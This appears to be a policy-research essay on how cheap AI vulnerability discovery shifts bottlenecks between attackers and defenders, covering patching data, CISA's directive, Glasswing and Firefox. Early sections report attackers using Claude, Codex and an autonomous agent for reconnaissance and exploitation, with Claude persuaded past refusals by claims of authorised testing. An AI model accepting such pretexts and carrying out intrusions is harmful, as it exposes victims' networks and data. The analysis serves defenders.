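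If cash-out is the bottleneck, hundreds of break-ins are worth little more than a few. A gang that can negotiate with ten victims a month will still negotiate with ten after 440 break-ins, and it gains only by picking the ten who will pay most. AI could help it choose, much as the model in the espionage campaign sorted stolen data by value. AI could also take over some of the negotiating, which would make small victims worth pursuing. Murphy and Stone expect cheaper attacks to reach organisations that have so far relied on being unattractive targets. Almost half of the compromised PaperCut installations were in education. This looks like an early example, though GreyNoise thinks it mostly reflects who buys PaperCut.

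### Unskilled individuals

Lack of skill used to limit beginners at nearly every step of an attack. AI can supply some of that skill, a gain that Rodriguez and colleagues call capability uplift, whereas the state group in Anthropic's case mainly gained throughput.

Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research team, studied the prompts a person gave an AI model while building a tool for denial-of-service attacks, which overload a website or network with traffic. The person did not seem to understand programming in any depth. They claimed to be testing their home network's protection, and after some discussion the model began to write the tool. This is real uplift, but for a crude form of attack that doesn't require breaking in.

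In another case, an attacker relied on AI for almost all the technical work. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* describes the attacker's logs, which OpenAnalysis examined. Claude did most of the reconnaissance, exploitation and review of stolen data, while the attacker supplied the targets, the goals and the login credentials for access. The attacker also used Codex for general research on criminal markets, so some attackers do ask AI for help with making money from a break-in, though this research falls well short of selling anything.

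Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tracked an attacker who also let an AI agent choose the targets. The attacker gave orders through the messaging service Telegram, and the agent looked for targets and their flaws, fetched exploit tools and launched attacks without further human help. The first exploitation attempts failed because of conditions on the target's side. The attacker also seems to have used Codex on folders of exploit code, so they were probably not a beginner.

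The PaperCut campaign doesn't show what a beginner can do either. GreyNoise had seen malicious traffic from the same internet address since early July, and the list of countries to avoid came from previous campaigns, which suggests the attacker had experience. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out large-scale attacks. That remains a forecast, since none of these cases shows a novice taking over a defended network.

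The risk of arrest still deters individuals. According to Murphy and Stone, investigators often identify attackers by human habits, such as reusing the same malicious software. A beginner is likely to leave more of these traces, and even the PaperCut attacker left a working folder open for anyone to read.

Refusals by AI models are a weaker barrier. In the logs OpenAnalysis examined, Codex refused some requests about live targets and criminal marketplaces, but Claude did most of the work after the attacker repeatedly described it as authorised testing. Attackers can also switch models. The attacker Unit 42 followed relied on DeepSeek and had set up four other Chinese models.

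## What limits defenders?

In the PaperCut campaign, AI agents saved the attacker hours of skilled work on each victim. Saving defenders the same hours leaves fewer machines open to attack only if defenders are short of working hours, and that varies widely among them. Some companies write their own software and fix it themselves. Volunteers maintain much of the open-source code (code that anyone may read and reuse) that those companies build on. Most organisations write little of the software they run and depend on other people's patches. Operators of waterworks, hospitals and factories often own equipment that they can hardly patch.

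### Companies that fix their own code

A company that finds a flaw in its own product doesn't have to persuade an outsider that the flaw is real or wait for someone else to write the patch. Murphy and Stone call the companies that do this best "leading-edge organizations" and say only a small percentage of companies qualify. Google, for example, used AI to find a flaw in the database engine SQLite that human reviewers had missed, and it was fixed before the faulty version came out. Users had no patch to install, so better discovery led directly to safer software. Leading-edge organizations come closest to the invented software maker that gained tenfold.

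Defenders run short of engineers' time, as software makers' objections to Project Zero's shorter deadlines suggest. But time and skill are not always enough. Murphy and Stone recall that attackers linked to the Chinese government broke into Microsoft in 2023, and that a US government review partly blamed the company's "inadequate" security culture. A model that finds more flaws would not have fixed that culture.

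### Volunteer maintainers

Maintainers of open-source software are short of time for triage, because somebody has to read each report before dismissing it. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, backlogs have forced reporting programmes to close, including those of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, and the Internet Bug Bounty on the platform HackerOne. These closures show that two programmes received more reports than they could triage, but not how many hours maintainers have or how many genuine reports go unread elsewhere.

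Extra reports can reduce the number of patches a volunteer maintainer writes. Suppose the maintainer has ten hours a week and needs one hour to check a report and four to write a patch. Two genuine reports fill the week and produce two patches. If six false reports arrive as well, checking all eight takes eight hours, which leaves enough time for half a patch. The slowest-step rule would predict no change in output, but it assumes that triage and patching have separate staff, and here one person does both.

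### Organisations that install other people's patches

For most organisations the work starts when a patch comes out. NIST, the US standards institute, says they fall behind because patching takes a lot of resources and can interrupt services that people depend on. It also says many organisations struggle to prioritise patches, test them, and meet their own deadlines.

Most measurements of patching cover flaws that attackers are known to have used, as listed in a catalogue kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. By February 2026 the catalogue held 1,517 flaws, about one in 200 of all those ever published. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. Over the same period, exploited flaws became the most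 common way into an organisation, accounting for 31% of breaches, compared with 13% for stolen or misused credentials.

The data come from more than 13,000 organisations and end in autumn 2025, so the surge in AI-assisted findings in 2026 can't explain the decline. A heavier workload may explain it, since the median organisation had about 50% more catalogue flaws to patch than the year before. CyberScoop put the earlier figure at 11.

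The largest set of figures comes from Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026), which analyses more than a billion records from over 10,000 organisations between 2022 and 2025. Each record is one catalogue flaw on one machine, so a flaw on 400 laptops produces 400 records. The organisations closed about 73 million records in 2022 and 473 million in 2025, yet the share still open after seven days rose from 56% to 63%. Qualys concludes that manual patching has reached a "human ceiling".

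The trend looks less steady in Qualys's own appendix, which uses years that run from November to October, to match Verizon's, and counts the days from the date CISA added a flaw to the catalogue.

| Year to October | Records | Open after 7 days | Open after 28 days | Open after 364 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 68.7 million | 61.5% | 44.6% | 18.0% |
| 2023 | 120.8 million | 70.7% | 34.8% | 7.3% |
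| 2024 | 295.8 million | 60.0% | 27.0% | 5.1% |
| 2025 | 527.3 million | 68.1% | 35.0% | 9.0% |

Patching mostly improved until 2024 and then got worse at every milestone. Compared with 2022, organisations in 2025 were slower in the first week but had a smaller share of records open after a month or a year. The number open grew, though, because there were many more records. It rose from 30.6 million to 184.3 million after 28 days, and from 12.3 million to 47.3 million after 364. The comparison with 2022 is doubtful because CISA had only just launched the catalogue. About two-thirds of the rise between 2024 and 2025 in the share still open after seven days was already present on the day of listing, when organisations had closed roughly 20% of the 2024 records but only 14% of the 2025 ones.

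Qualys also compared the speed of patching with the speed of attack for 52 well-known flaws. For 88% of them, the average organisation took longer to patch than attackers took to start exploiting the flaw. Attackers had used 26 of the 52 before the public knew of them, and another three on the day of disclosure. Faster patching could not have prevented the first attacks on those 29, though it would have shortened the period of exposure afterwards. Defenders had at least a day's warning of the other 23, but Qualys' percentage implies that the average organisation patched 17 of them only after attacks had begun. One was a flaw in Oracle's WebLogic server software, which attackers first exploited 71 days after disclosure and the average organisation took 242 days to fix.

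These results probably exaggerate how often attackers win. A flaw enters CISA's catalogue only after somebody has exploited it, so one that every organisation patched in time would never appear there. Qualys concedes that its 52 flaws are not a random sample, because it chose those with complete records of exploitation. It also compares the time of the first known attack on anyone with the time the average organisation took to make the repair, although most organisations were probably not among the first victims. Qualys recommends automating repairs and sells software that does this. Its billion records are still useful for measuring how long flaws stay open, but the explanation for the delay is Qualys' own interpretation.

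Verizon's report isn't an independent check, because Qualys contributed data to it. So did another security vendor, as Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* (2026) states.

### Knowing what is installed

An organisation can't patch a machine it has forgotten. Qualys found that the average time to fix a flaw is often several times the median, because a minority of machines take a very long time to patch. For Spring4Shell, a 2022 flaw in a common framework for web applications, the median was 49 days and the average 266. Qualys says these slow machines include forgotten servers, remote laptops and systems that staff installed without telling the IT department.

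It gives the example of Follina, a flaw in a Windows diagnostic tool that attackers could trigger through a Word document. The average affected organisation had about 400 vulnerable machines, and adding up the days each stayed vulnerable gives about 33,000 machine-days of exposure. Of that exposure, 36% came in the 30 days before disclosure, when attackers already knew of the flaw and no patch existed. Another 19% came in the next 23 days, when most of the patching took place. The remaining 44% came later, from machines that were still unpatched, about 15 of which were vulnerable after a year.

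Patching twice as fast in the first 23 days would have avoided only a small part of the total unless the organisation had also reached the stragglers. An accurate list of machines may help more with these than a faster way to write or test patches.

### A three-day deadline

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding directive issued on 10 June, orders US federal civilian agencies to patch flaws according to risk and to ask four questions about each one.

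- Can outsiders reach the affected machine?
- Is the flaw in the catalogue of exploited flaws?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the exploit?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

If a flaw meets the worst case on all four conditions, the agency has three days to fix it and must check whether an intruder has already used it, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that three of the four are enough, and that earlier federal deadlines averaged two to three weeks. Agencies must meet the new deadlines by 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, has set the same date for its own matching rules.

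CISA doesn't expect agencies to need more staff, because they can postpone the less dangerous patches. It looked at one agency's flaws and found that 1% would need a fix within three days, while more than 60% could wait for the next regular update. If that agency is typical, and agencies had been treating the flaws that could wait as urgent, much of their shortage of time came from the order in which they fixed flaws. But CISA did not name the agency, and data from one agency isn't enough to establish what is normal for more than a hundred.

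Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue, doubts that so many agencies can yet patch in three days. Wiley calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the guidance doesn't cover flaws without a patch. More than half of Qualys' 52 flaws were already under attack by the day of disclosure, so a patching deadline for flaws like those would often start too late to prevent the first break-ins.

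The directive also covers forgotten machines. It requires agencies to identify and tag everything outsiders can reach, and to confirm their list of exposed internet addresses every quarter (CISA, 2026).

Federal agencies may already have only days to address flaws that attackers are exploiting. On Tuesday 27 October 2026, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had given them until that Thursday to address exploited flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. It was unclear how many attacks had succeeded by then.

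### Organisations that spend little on security

The organisations furthest from a three-day repair are what Murphy and Stone call "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, employ too few security staff and install patches slowly. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19% had trained any staff in cybersecurity in the past year. A business without an update policy may still patch quickly, for example if it is a small shop whose computers update automatically, but the other two figures are consistent with low investment in security.

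Firms may neglect security because they expect prevention to cost more than it saves them. If managers think there is a 1% chance each year of an attack that would cost £500,000, the expected annual loss is £5,000, and they will not spend £50,000 a year on prevention. Some of the damage also falls on others, such as customers whose data leaks, and the firm rarely has to pay for it. Murphy and Stone observe that these firms tend to increase their spending sharply only after an attack has succeeded.

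These defenders are limited by their unwillingness to pay for security at all, and a better tool won't help if nobody buys it. If cheaper attacks raised the chance of a break-in from 1% to 10%, the expected loss would reach £50,000 and the same managers would have a reason to act. They would have to notice the change first, and Murphy and Stone think many will notice only after suffering substantial damage. Even then, old systems and procedures are expensive to replace, and advances in AI don't straightforwardly make that easier.

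### Equipment that can hardly be patched

A water utility can usually let its office computers update themselves, but it often turns off automatic updates on the equipment that controls pumps and valves, because a faulty update or an unplanned restart could interrupt the supply. Staff then install available patches by hand when the plant can tolerate the work. The utility is limited by how much downtime it can allow, as is a hospital whose machines are in use day and night.

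Qualys reported median repair times of under 14 days for laptops and other endpoints, but 232 days for a flaw in the operating system of Cisco's routers and switches, 231 for a flaw in F5's network devices, and 116 for a flaw in the Veeam backup software. Attackers had been exploiting the Cisco flaw for 30 days before its disclosure. Most of these network devices and servers are easier to patch than a pump controller.

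A small share of flaws may never be fixed. In the year to October 2025, the share of records still open fell only from 9.7% to 9.0% between day 280 and day 364. Qualys infers that repairs had almost stopped, and names old system designs, unclear ownership and restrictions on downtime as causes. But the 364-day figure includes flaws that Qualys had observed for less than a year, so it is weak evidence of how long the last few percent stay open.

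Operators can protect such equipment without patching it by dividing the network so that someone who breaks into an office computer can't reach the pumps. CISA makes a related argument for leaving machines inside agency networks out of its most urgent category. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026), the agency believes that intruders who are already inside mostly rely on valid credentials and weak settings, and that dividing networks and stronger logins work better against them. The PaperCut campaign only partly supports this, because the attacker sometimes took over a whole network through old, unpatched flaws.

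### Too few people or slow procedure

A long delay can come from a backlog of work or from a rule about when work may happen. Extra staff shorten the backlog but may hardly affect a delay caused by the rule. Suppose a company needs ten days to test a patch and installs patches only in a monthly maintenance window. If patches become ready at random times, they wait an average of 15 days for the next window, for a total of 25 days. Doubling the number of testers might halve the testing time and cut the total to 20 days. Switching to weekly windows with the same testers would cut it from 25 days to 13.5.

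Most of the evidence that defenders are short of staff comes from their growing workload. Verizon found that the number of flaws rose while the share fully fixed fell. In Qualys' data, the number of records grew by 78% between 2024 and 2025, and the share still open rose at every milestone. Murphy and Stone also cite a general shortage of cybersecurity professionals and the small security budgets of small organisations.

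Other figures are hard to explain by staffing alone. Qualys' records grew almost eightfold in four years, but the median time from detecting a flaw to closing it fell from 11 days to 9. The organisations can hardly have hired eight times as many people, so most repairs must take very little labour. That is plausible, because one automatic update can close several flaws on thousands of machines. The number of records is therefore a poor measure of the work, which weakens Qualys' claim that volume overwhelmed the teams.

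The share of records still open seven days after a scanner first detected the flaw was even steadier, at between 58% and 64% in each of the four years. Qualys attributes the delay to testing, the order in which patches have to go out, and limits on when changes may happen. A monthly patching schedule would produce a similarly stable share whatever the workload, but the data include only dates, which aren't enough to confirm the cause.

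Qualys's 9-day median is consistent with Verizon's 43 days. Qualys measures the time to fix each machine and leaves out machines that were never fixed. Verizon measures how long an organisation takes to fix a flaw completely, which depends on its slowest machines. An organisation can fix its laptops quickly and still take months to fix a few servers that can be restarted only on certain nights. Qualys attributes the slow repair of servers to these restrictions and to manual updates, and more staff would speed up only the manual updates.

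Some delays don't involve a patch. Verizon looked at the cloud accounts of companies' suppliers and found that half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions took almost eight months to resolve. Changing a weak password needs little testing and no maintenance window, so it's more likely that nobody was responsible for the account or nobody thought the problem was urgent.

If federal agencies patch faster under BOD 26-04, their repair times alone won't show whether staffing or the usual schedule had been limiting them, because the directive changes both. It frees staff by postponing patches for less dangerous flaws, and it overrides the usual schedule with a three-day deadline.

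## What happened when finding flaws became cheap?

Finding flaws became much cheaper in 2026. In mid-October OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the run cost about $1.2 million in computing credits and found 2,300 candidate flaws. It also produced 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine. That is roughly $1,280 per exploit, compared with the $20,000 that the hacking contest Pwn2Own has historically paid for one.

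Easier discovery should have led to many more repairs if defenders were short of known flaws to fix, but mostly to a longer backlog if triage, patching or deployment was holding them back. The fullest public record on this comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started on 7 April 2026. About 50 organisations that build or maintain widely used software got access to Mythos Preview to search their own code, and Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, points out that outsiders can follow only the open-source part, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own flaws quietly.

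### The count in May

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the state of the open-source work as of 22 May. A candidate is any unchecked crash or suspected flaw that the model produces.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 |
| Candidates that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of these, the number that people had assessed | 1,752 |
| Valid | 1,587 |
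| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |

Six outside security firms did most of the assessing, and Anthropic did the rest. They had assessed 28% of the candidates that looked serious. Of those, 91% were real and 62% were as serious as the model had claimed. Most of the drop from 6,202 to 1,094 is therefore due to candidates that nobody had assessed yet rather than to false alarms. If the same share of the remaining candidates proved serious, the total would be nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

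By a slightly different count, Anthropic estimated that it had disclosed 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers. It had sent some of these without review because the maintainers had asked for them, and for those it relied on the model's own severity rating. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530, or 14%. Another 827 confirmed flaws were still waiting for disclosure.

Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities to 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, according to totals that Coopersmith (2026) relayed to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Of these, 1,066 were less serious flaws, and Anthropic knew of patches for 22 of them, about 2%. Maintainers seem to have started with the more dangerous flaws, as CISA now tells federal agencies to do.

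Reviewers and maintainers both had backlogs. On the reviewers' side, 93% of the candidate flaws had not reached any maintainer. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, calculated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through them at its pace so far, though triage might rule out many. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow its disclosures because they needed more time to design patches, which suggests that finding flaws was not their only bottleneck.

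Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. First, much of the 90-day disclosure period remained, so more patches would come. Second, Anthropic was probably undercounting patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without a public notice, and Anthropic has to search for those fixes itself. Third, the model was adding to the load of "an already-overloaded security ecosystem", even at what Anthropic called a relatively slow pace of disclosure.

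### From June to November

Anthropic publishes its totals on a dashboard and lists individual findings in a ledger. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, has compared the two several times. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), his September tally, reports that 202 of 26,153 findings in the ledger (0.8%) were marked "fixed", while the dashboard listed 421 patches.

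| | May and June | September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Patched, on the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Status "fixed" in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) highlights the last row. Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings in two months but only 15 fixes, which Garrity considers damning. KIberblick's comparison of the two sources makes the result look less bad. The dashboard counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. By that count there were 208 new patches, which is still fewer than two for every hundred new candidates.

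But maintainers never saw most of the candidates, so the candidate count is a poor measure of how well they kept up. Anthropic (2026) says it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects by 2 November. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports and patched 629 of the flaws, 12% of those reported. At least 3,006 flaws therefore had an acknowledged report but no known patch.

Reviewers also still had a backlog. The firms had reviewed 6,376 findings, 17% of the total, and Anthropic still described human review as "the rate limiting step". *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic tried to get round this by launching a scanner on 8 October that maintainers can request for their own projects, provided they triage the results themselves. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked to receive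 everything. Both measures shift triage from paid reviewers to maintainers, many of them volunteers.

Some of that extra reading was wasted. By November the number of unreviewed reports had fallen to 3,225. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company stopped counting many reported findings because they duplicated its other findings, along with some that it had withdrawn. The ledger marks 1,654 findings as duplicates, which Anthropic's glossary defines as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. That definition doesn't support Garrity's interpretation of the duplicates as a sign that other people find and fix the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Flaws that were already known elsewhere fall under "withdrawn", a category with 419 findings.

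Other people do find the same flaws, though. In September Garrity counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The developers of OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, say they have seen a number of cases in which a second researcher independently found a flaw that AI tools had already identified. They now plan to release fixes more often instead of saving them up. If a second researcher can find a flaw, an attacker might too, which makes it more dangerous to leave the flaw in a queue.

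### The view from two open-source projects

Daniel Stenberg, the maintainer of cURL, had complained for some time about worthless AI-written reports. In April 2026 he noted that this problem had gone away. The reports were better and the rate of confirmed flaws was higher than before AI tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). He expected the good reports to overload maintainers even more, because somebody has to act on them.

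His experience with Glasswing was less favourable. On 6 November he said he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed or started analysing, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but of low severity, and nine still awaited a verdict. VulnCheck sees this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are real, but that figure covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed. It also counts flaws that were already known and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. VulnCheck connects the cURL reports with the new scanner, so outside firms had probably not checked them first. If so, comparing the two figures shows how much triage the firms had been doing.

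On 26 October cURL began accepting reports of low and medium severity only as public issues. The maintainers no longer have to handle these reports in confidence, but attackers can read them too.

The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, stopped all its security work from 17 September to 6 October. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, explains that unpaid volunteers do most of the triage and patching in that field, and that the break was meant to help them keep going. No emergency came up during the break. The foundation still published a record 34 flaws in September, all before the break began.

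### Firefox

Mozilla got a very different result with the same model. Its *The zero-days are numbered* announced in April that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview. Firefox 148 had fixed 22 found by the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Across all its April releases, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025 and 60 to 70 in February and March.

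*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 14 high-severity flaws among the earlier 22 were almost a fifth of all the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in 2025. On that basis, the 180 in Firefox 150 are about two and a half times the 2025 total.

Mozilla seems to have been limited by discovery, since it fixed more flaws once it learned of more. But a strict test of a bottleneck requires everything else to stay the same, and the effort Mozilla put into fixing flaws changed too. More than 100 people contributed code, and Mozilla writes of "long days over the last few months". It could move engineers to the work, which few volunteer projects can do. It is unclear whether it could keep up April's rate for a year.

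Mozilla had also reduced the work of triage. Its early experiments with models such as GPT-4 had produced too many false alarms to be useful at scale. In the new system, the model writes and runs a test case to trigger each suspected flaw, and flaws that can't be reproduced are dropped. Mozilla connected this to its existing process for removing duplicates, tracking flaws and releasing fixes, and worked closely with the engineers who received the reports. So the rise from 22 to 271 comes partly from the model and partly from what Mozilla had built around it.

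Other software makers that repair their own products also fixed far more flaws. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 in November, according to the following week's edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), compared with about 100 a month in 2025. Anthropic reported that business customers had used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and attributed the speed largely to their fixing their own code.

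Microsoft's customers, though, still have to install the same 1,100 repairs. A flaw in the part of the Linux kernel that accepts network connections shows how the delay can move from fixing flaws to installing the fixes. An Anthropic researcher reported the flaw, and the kernel's developers released a four-line fix in mid-October. On 31 October two large distributors of Linux, Ubuntu and Red Hat, still listed their systems as vulnerable. Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers that accept the kind of connection Anthropic's demonstration used, and saw scans that seemed to be looking for the flaw. Hackaday had not seen mass exploitation by 6 November. By finding and fixing the flaw, defenders gave attackers a description of it before many owners could install the fix.

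The 271 fixes are also a poor measure of how many break-ins were prevented. Mozilla doesn't usually build exploits to check whether attackers could use a flaw, and a single serious flaw usually isn't enough to take over Firefox, because the browser has several layers of protection. Some of these layers held against the model. Mozilla had closed off one entire escape route by changing the browser's design, and its logs show the model trying that route many times without success.

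### Figures from two security companies

HackerOne runs programmes in which outside researchers report flaws to organisations, often for a reward. *Finding Fast, Fixing Slow* (Aggarwal and Singh, 2026) analyses its data for the year to March 2026. Reports rose by 76%, and the median time to fix a flaw fell by more than 70%. Yet organisations fixed 46% fewer flaws each month, and the backlog of confirmed but unfixed flaws grew more than 21-fold.

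The median time to fix a flaw can fall even as teams fix fewer flaws, because it covers only fixed flaws. A team that handles the quick cases and leaves the rest will look faster. Aggarwal and Singh suspect that teams are being selective, but teams don't seem to be favouring the worst flaws, since the share of critical reports they resolved fell from over 83% to under 40%. The slowest-step rule doesn't predict that output will fall, but it can fall where the same people read the reports and write the patches.

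HackerOne's other publications give different numbers. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* gives a 19% rise in fixes alongside the same 76% rise in reports. In its annual report, HackerOne (2026) puts the growth in open valid reports from 2024 to 2026 at 131%. The starting point may explain some of the gap. A backlog that starts at zero and grows by 100 flaws every month is twelve times as large after the twelfth month as after the first, even though it is growing no faster. HackerOne sells help with fixing flaws, so it benefits if customers worry about their backlogs. All its figures show reports growing faster than fixes, but none is a reliable guide to how much faster.

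Palo Alto Networks said at the Black Hat security conference that its AI system had found 14,090 confirmed flaws in 3,915 open-source projects within two months, Network World reported. That is more than twice the 6,009 that Anthropic's outside firms had confirmed by November, but the counts aren't directly comparable because Palo Alto's own AI agents did the checking. The company presented the figure together with new firewall software meant to block attacks before a patch exists, and Network World doesn't report how many of the flaws were fixed. The claim is evidence that finding flaws takes little effort, but it doesn't show whether anybody is safer.

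Withers left open whether stronger systems find everything that weaker ones do. In Palo Alto's test, one model found 235 flaws and another found 139, and 93 of the 139 appeared in no other model's results. If that holds generally, a defender with the best model would still miss flaws that an attacker with a weaker one could find.

### Schneier's doubts

In April, the security expert Bruce Schneier called Mozilla's 271 fixes "an extraordinary number" (Schneier 2026, *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*). He was much more critical of Anthropic's May figures (Schneier 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). He found it "weird" that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, saw "something fishy about the data that I don't understand", and objected that Anthropic asked for trust instead of releasing details. He also denied, without giving evidence, that Mythos finds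 flaws better than other models. The Firefox results don't settle this question because Mozilla improved its own tools at the same time.

Anthropic's ledger partly answers the complaint about details. For each finding it contains a cryptographic fingerprint, a string of characters that anyone can calculate from the full description but that doesn't reveal it. Once the disclosure period ends and Anthropic publishes the description, outsiders can check that it matches, so Anthropic can't rewrite a finding afterwards without being noticed. Outsiders can't tell from the fingerprint whether an unpublished finding is real or serious, so they still have to take most of the 37,966 on trust. Anthropic was also slow to publish at first. In June Garrity found ten findings past the 90-day mark that it had not revealed, and the ledger had not changed since its launch almost three weeks earlier.

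### Other explanations for the small number of patches

A low patch count doesn't prove that maintainers are the bottleneck, because the count may have come too early, as Anthropic argued in May. By September, every report from before 22 May was more than 90 days old, so the later figures allow a rough check. Anthropic then knew of 421 patches across all its reports. Even if all of them were for the 1,596 flaws it had reported by May, maintainers would have patched only 26% of that group. Some of the 1,596 may since have been removed as duplicates, which would raise the share somewhat. The early count explains part of the low number in May, but most of the gap between reported and patched flaws remained after 90 days.

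Missed patches could account for more. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic's work, more than twice the number marked as fixed in the ledger. Anthropic uses Claude to look for silent fixes and probably misses some. But for half of the 5,087 reported flaws to have a patch, Anthropic would have to have missed about three patches for every one it knows of.

The explanation I find hardest to dismiss is that many of the flaws aren't worth fixing.

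In Garrity's September tally of flaws whose severity both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. CNCF's *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from a foundation that hosts open-source projects, describes reports of flaws that pose little or no risk. For instance, if a program can be used only by someone who already has full control of the machine, a way to misuse that control is not a vulnerability.

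Attackers also use very few flaws. Hackaday notes that of roughly 95,000 flaws that entered the public catalogue in 2026, about 200 are on CISA's list of exploited ones. VulnCheck found evidence of attacks for two of Anthropic's 442. These counts leave out unnoticed attacks, and some flaws may be missing because they were patched in time. Still, a maintainer who ignores most reports may be choosing sensibly, in which case the number of unpatched flaws overstates the danger.

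That would only move the bottleneck from patching to triage, because each of the minor reports CNCF describes can take hours or days to evaluate. It also doesn't fully explain why 455 of the 530 flaws that Anthropic counted as high or critical in May had no known patch. Up to 175 of the 530 were rated only by the model, whose ratings maintainers often lower, but people had assessed the rest.

Which flaws are worth fixing also depends on who has to fix them. Mozilla fixed the 80 moderate and 11 low-severity flaws in Firefox 150 along with the serious ones, both to correct the program's behaviour and to add a layer of defence. A volunteer with ten hours a week could reasonably have left all 91 unfixed.

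## Can the same AI also relieve patching?

A model that finds a flaw can often write the fix as well, and an AI agent could in principle test and install it. There is good evidence that AI can write patches, but much weaker evidence that it can test and install them. This gives limited support to the view that the backlogs of 2026 exist only because developers applied AI to discovery first, and that defenders will catch up once they use the same models for the rest of the work.

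### Writing patches

The largest public test is DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, whose final took place in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. Early accounts of the final gave the joint discovery rate as 77% because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws.

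The systems patched four out of five of the planted flaws they found, and teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. DARPA's cost of about $152 per task covers any item that scored, including a demonstration of a flaw without a patch. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending on computing and models at $359,000. That is about $6,600 for each of the 54 flaws the teams patched (43 planted and 11 real), including the cost of finding them.

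The systems searched for real flaws already present in the programs as well as the planted ones. CyberScoop reports that they patched 11 of the 12 real flaws in Java code and none of the six in C, the language of the Linux kernel and much other basic software. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the contest's data and counted 25 real flaws, 12 of which the systems patched. Several of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team.

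The contest's rules penalized speculative patches lightly. A patch earned up to six points and a demonstration of a flaw up to two, while a team that got half its submissions wrong lost only 6% of its score on that challenge. Only 32% and 23% of the patches from two of the finalists were correct, compared with 84% and 79% for the top two teams. Reading the incorrect patches would take a maintainer far more than 6% of the working week.

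Anthropic says that customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's own programs and can propose fixes, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7. By comparison, it says that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average.

Anthropic doesn't say how many customers used the tool, how many flaws it found, or how many of the patches were correct and reached the machines that needed them. If 1,000 companies used the tool, 2,100 patches would be about two each. Still, the claim fits the contest's result that writing a patch can be quick when nobody has to persuade an outside maintainer to accept it.

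### How often the patches are right

The simplest test of a patch is whether the input that used to crash the program still does. A patch can pass this test and still be wrong, because it may block only one way of reaching the flaw, or stop the crash by disabling something that users need.

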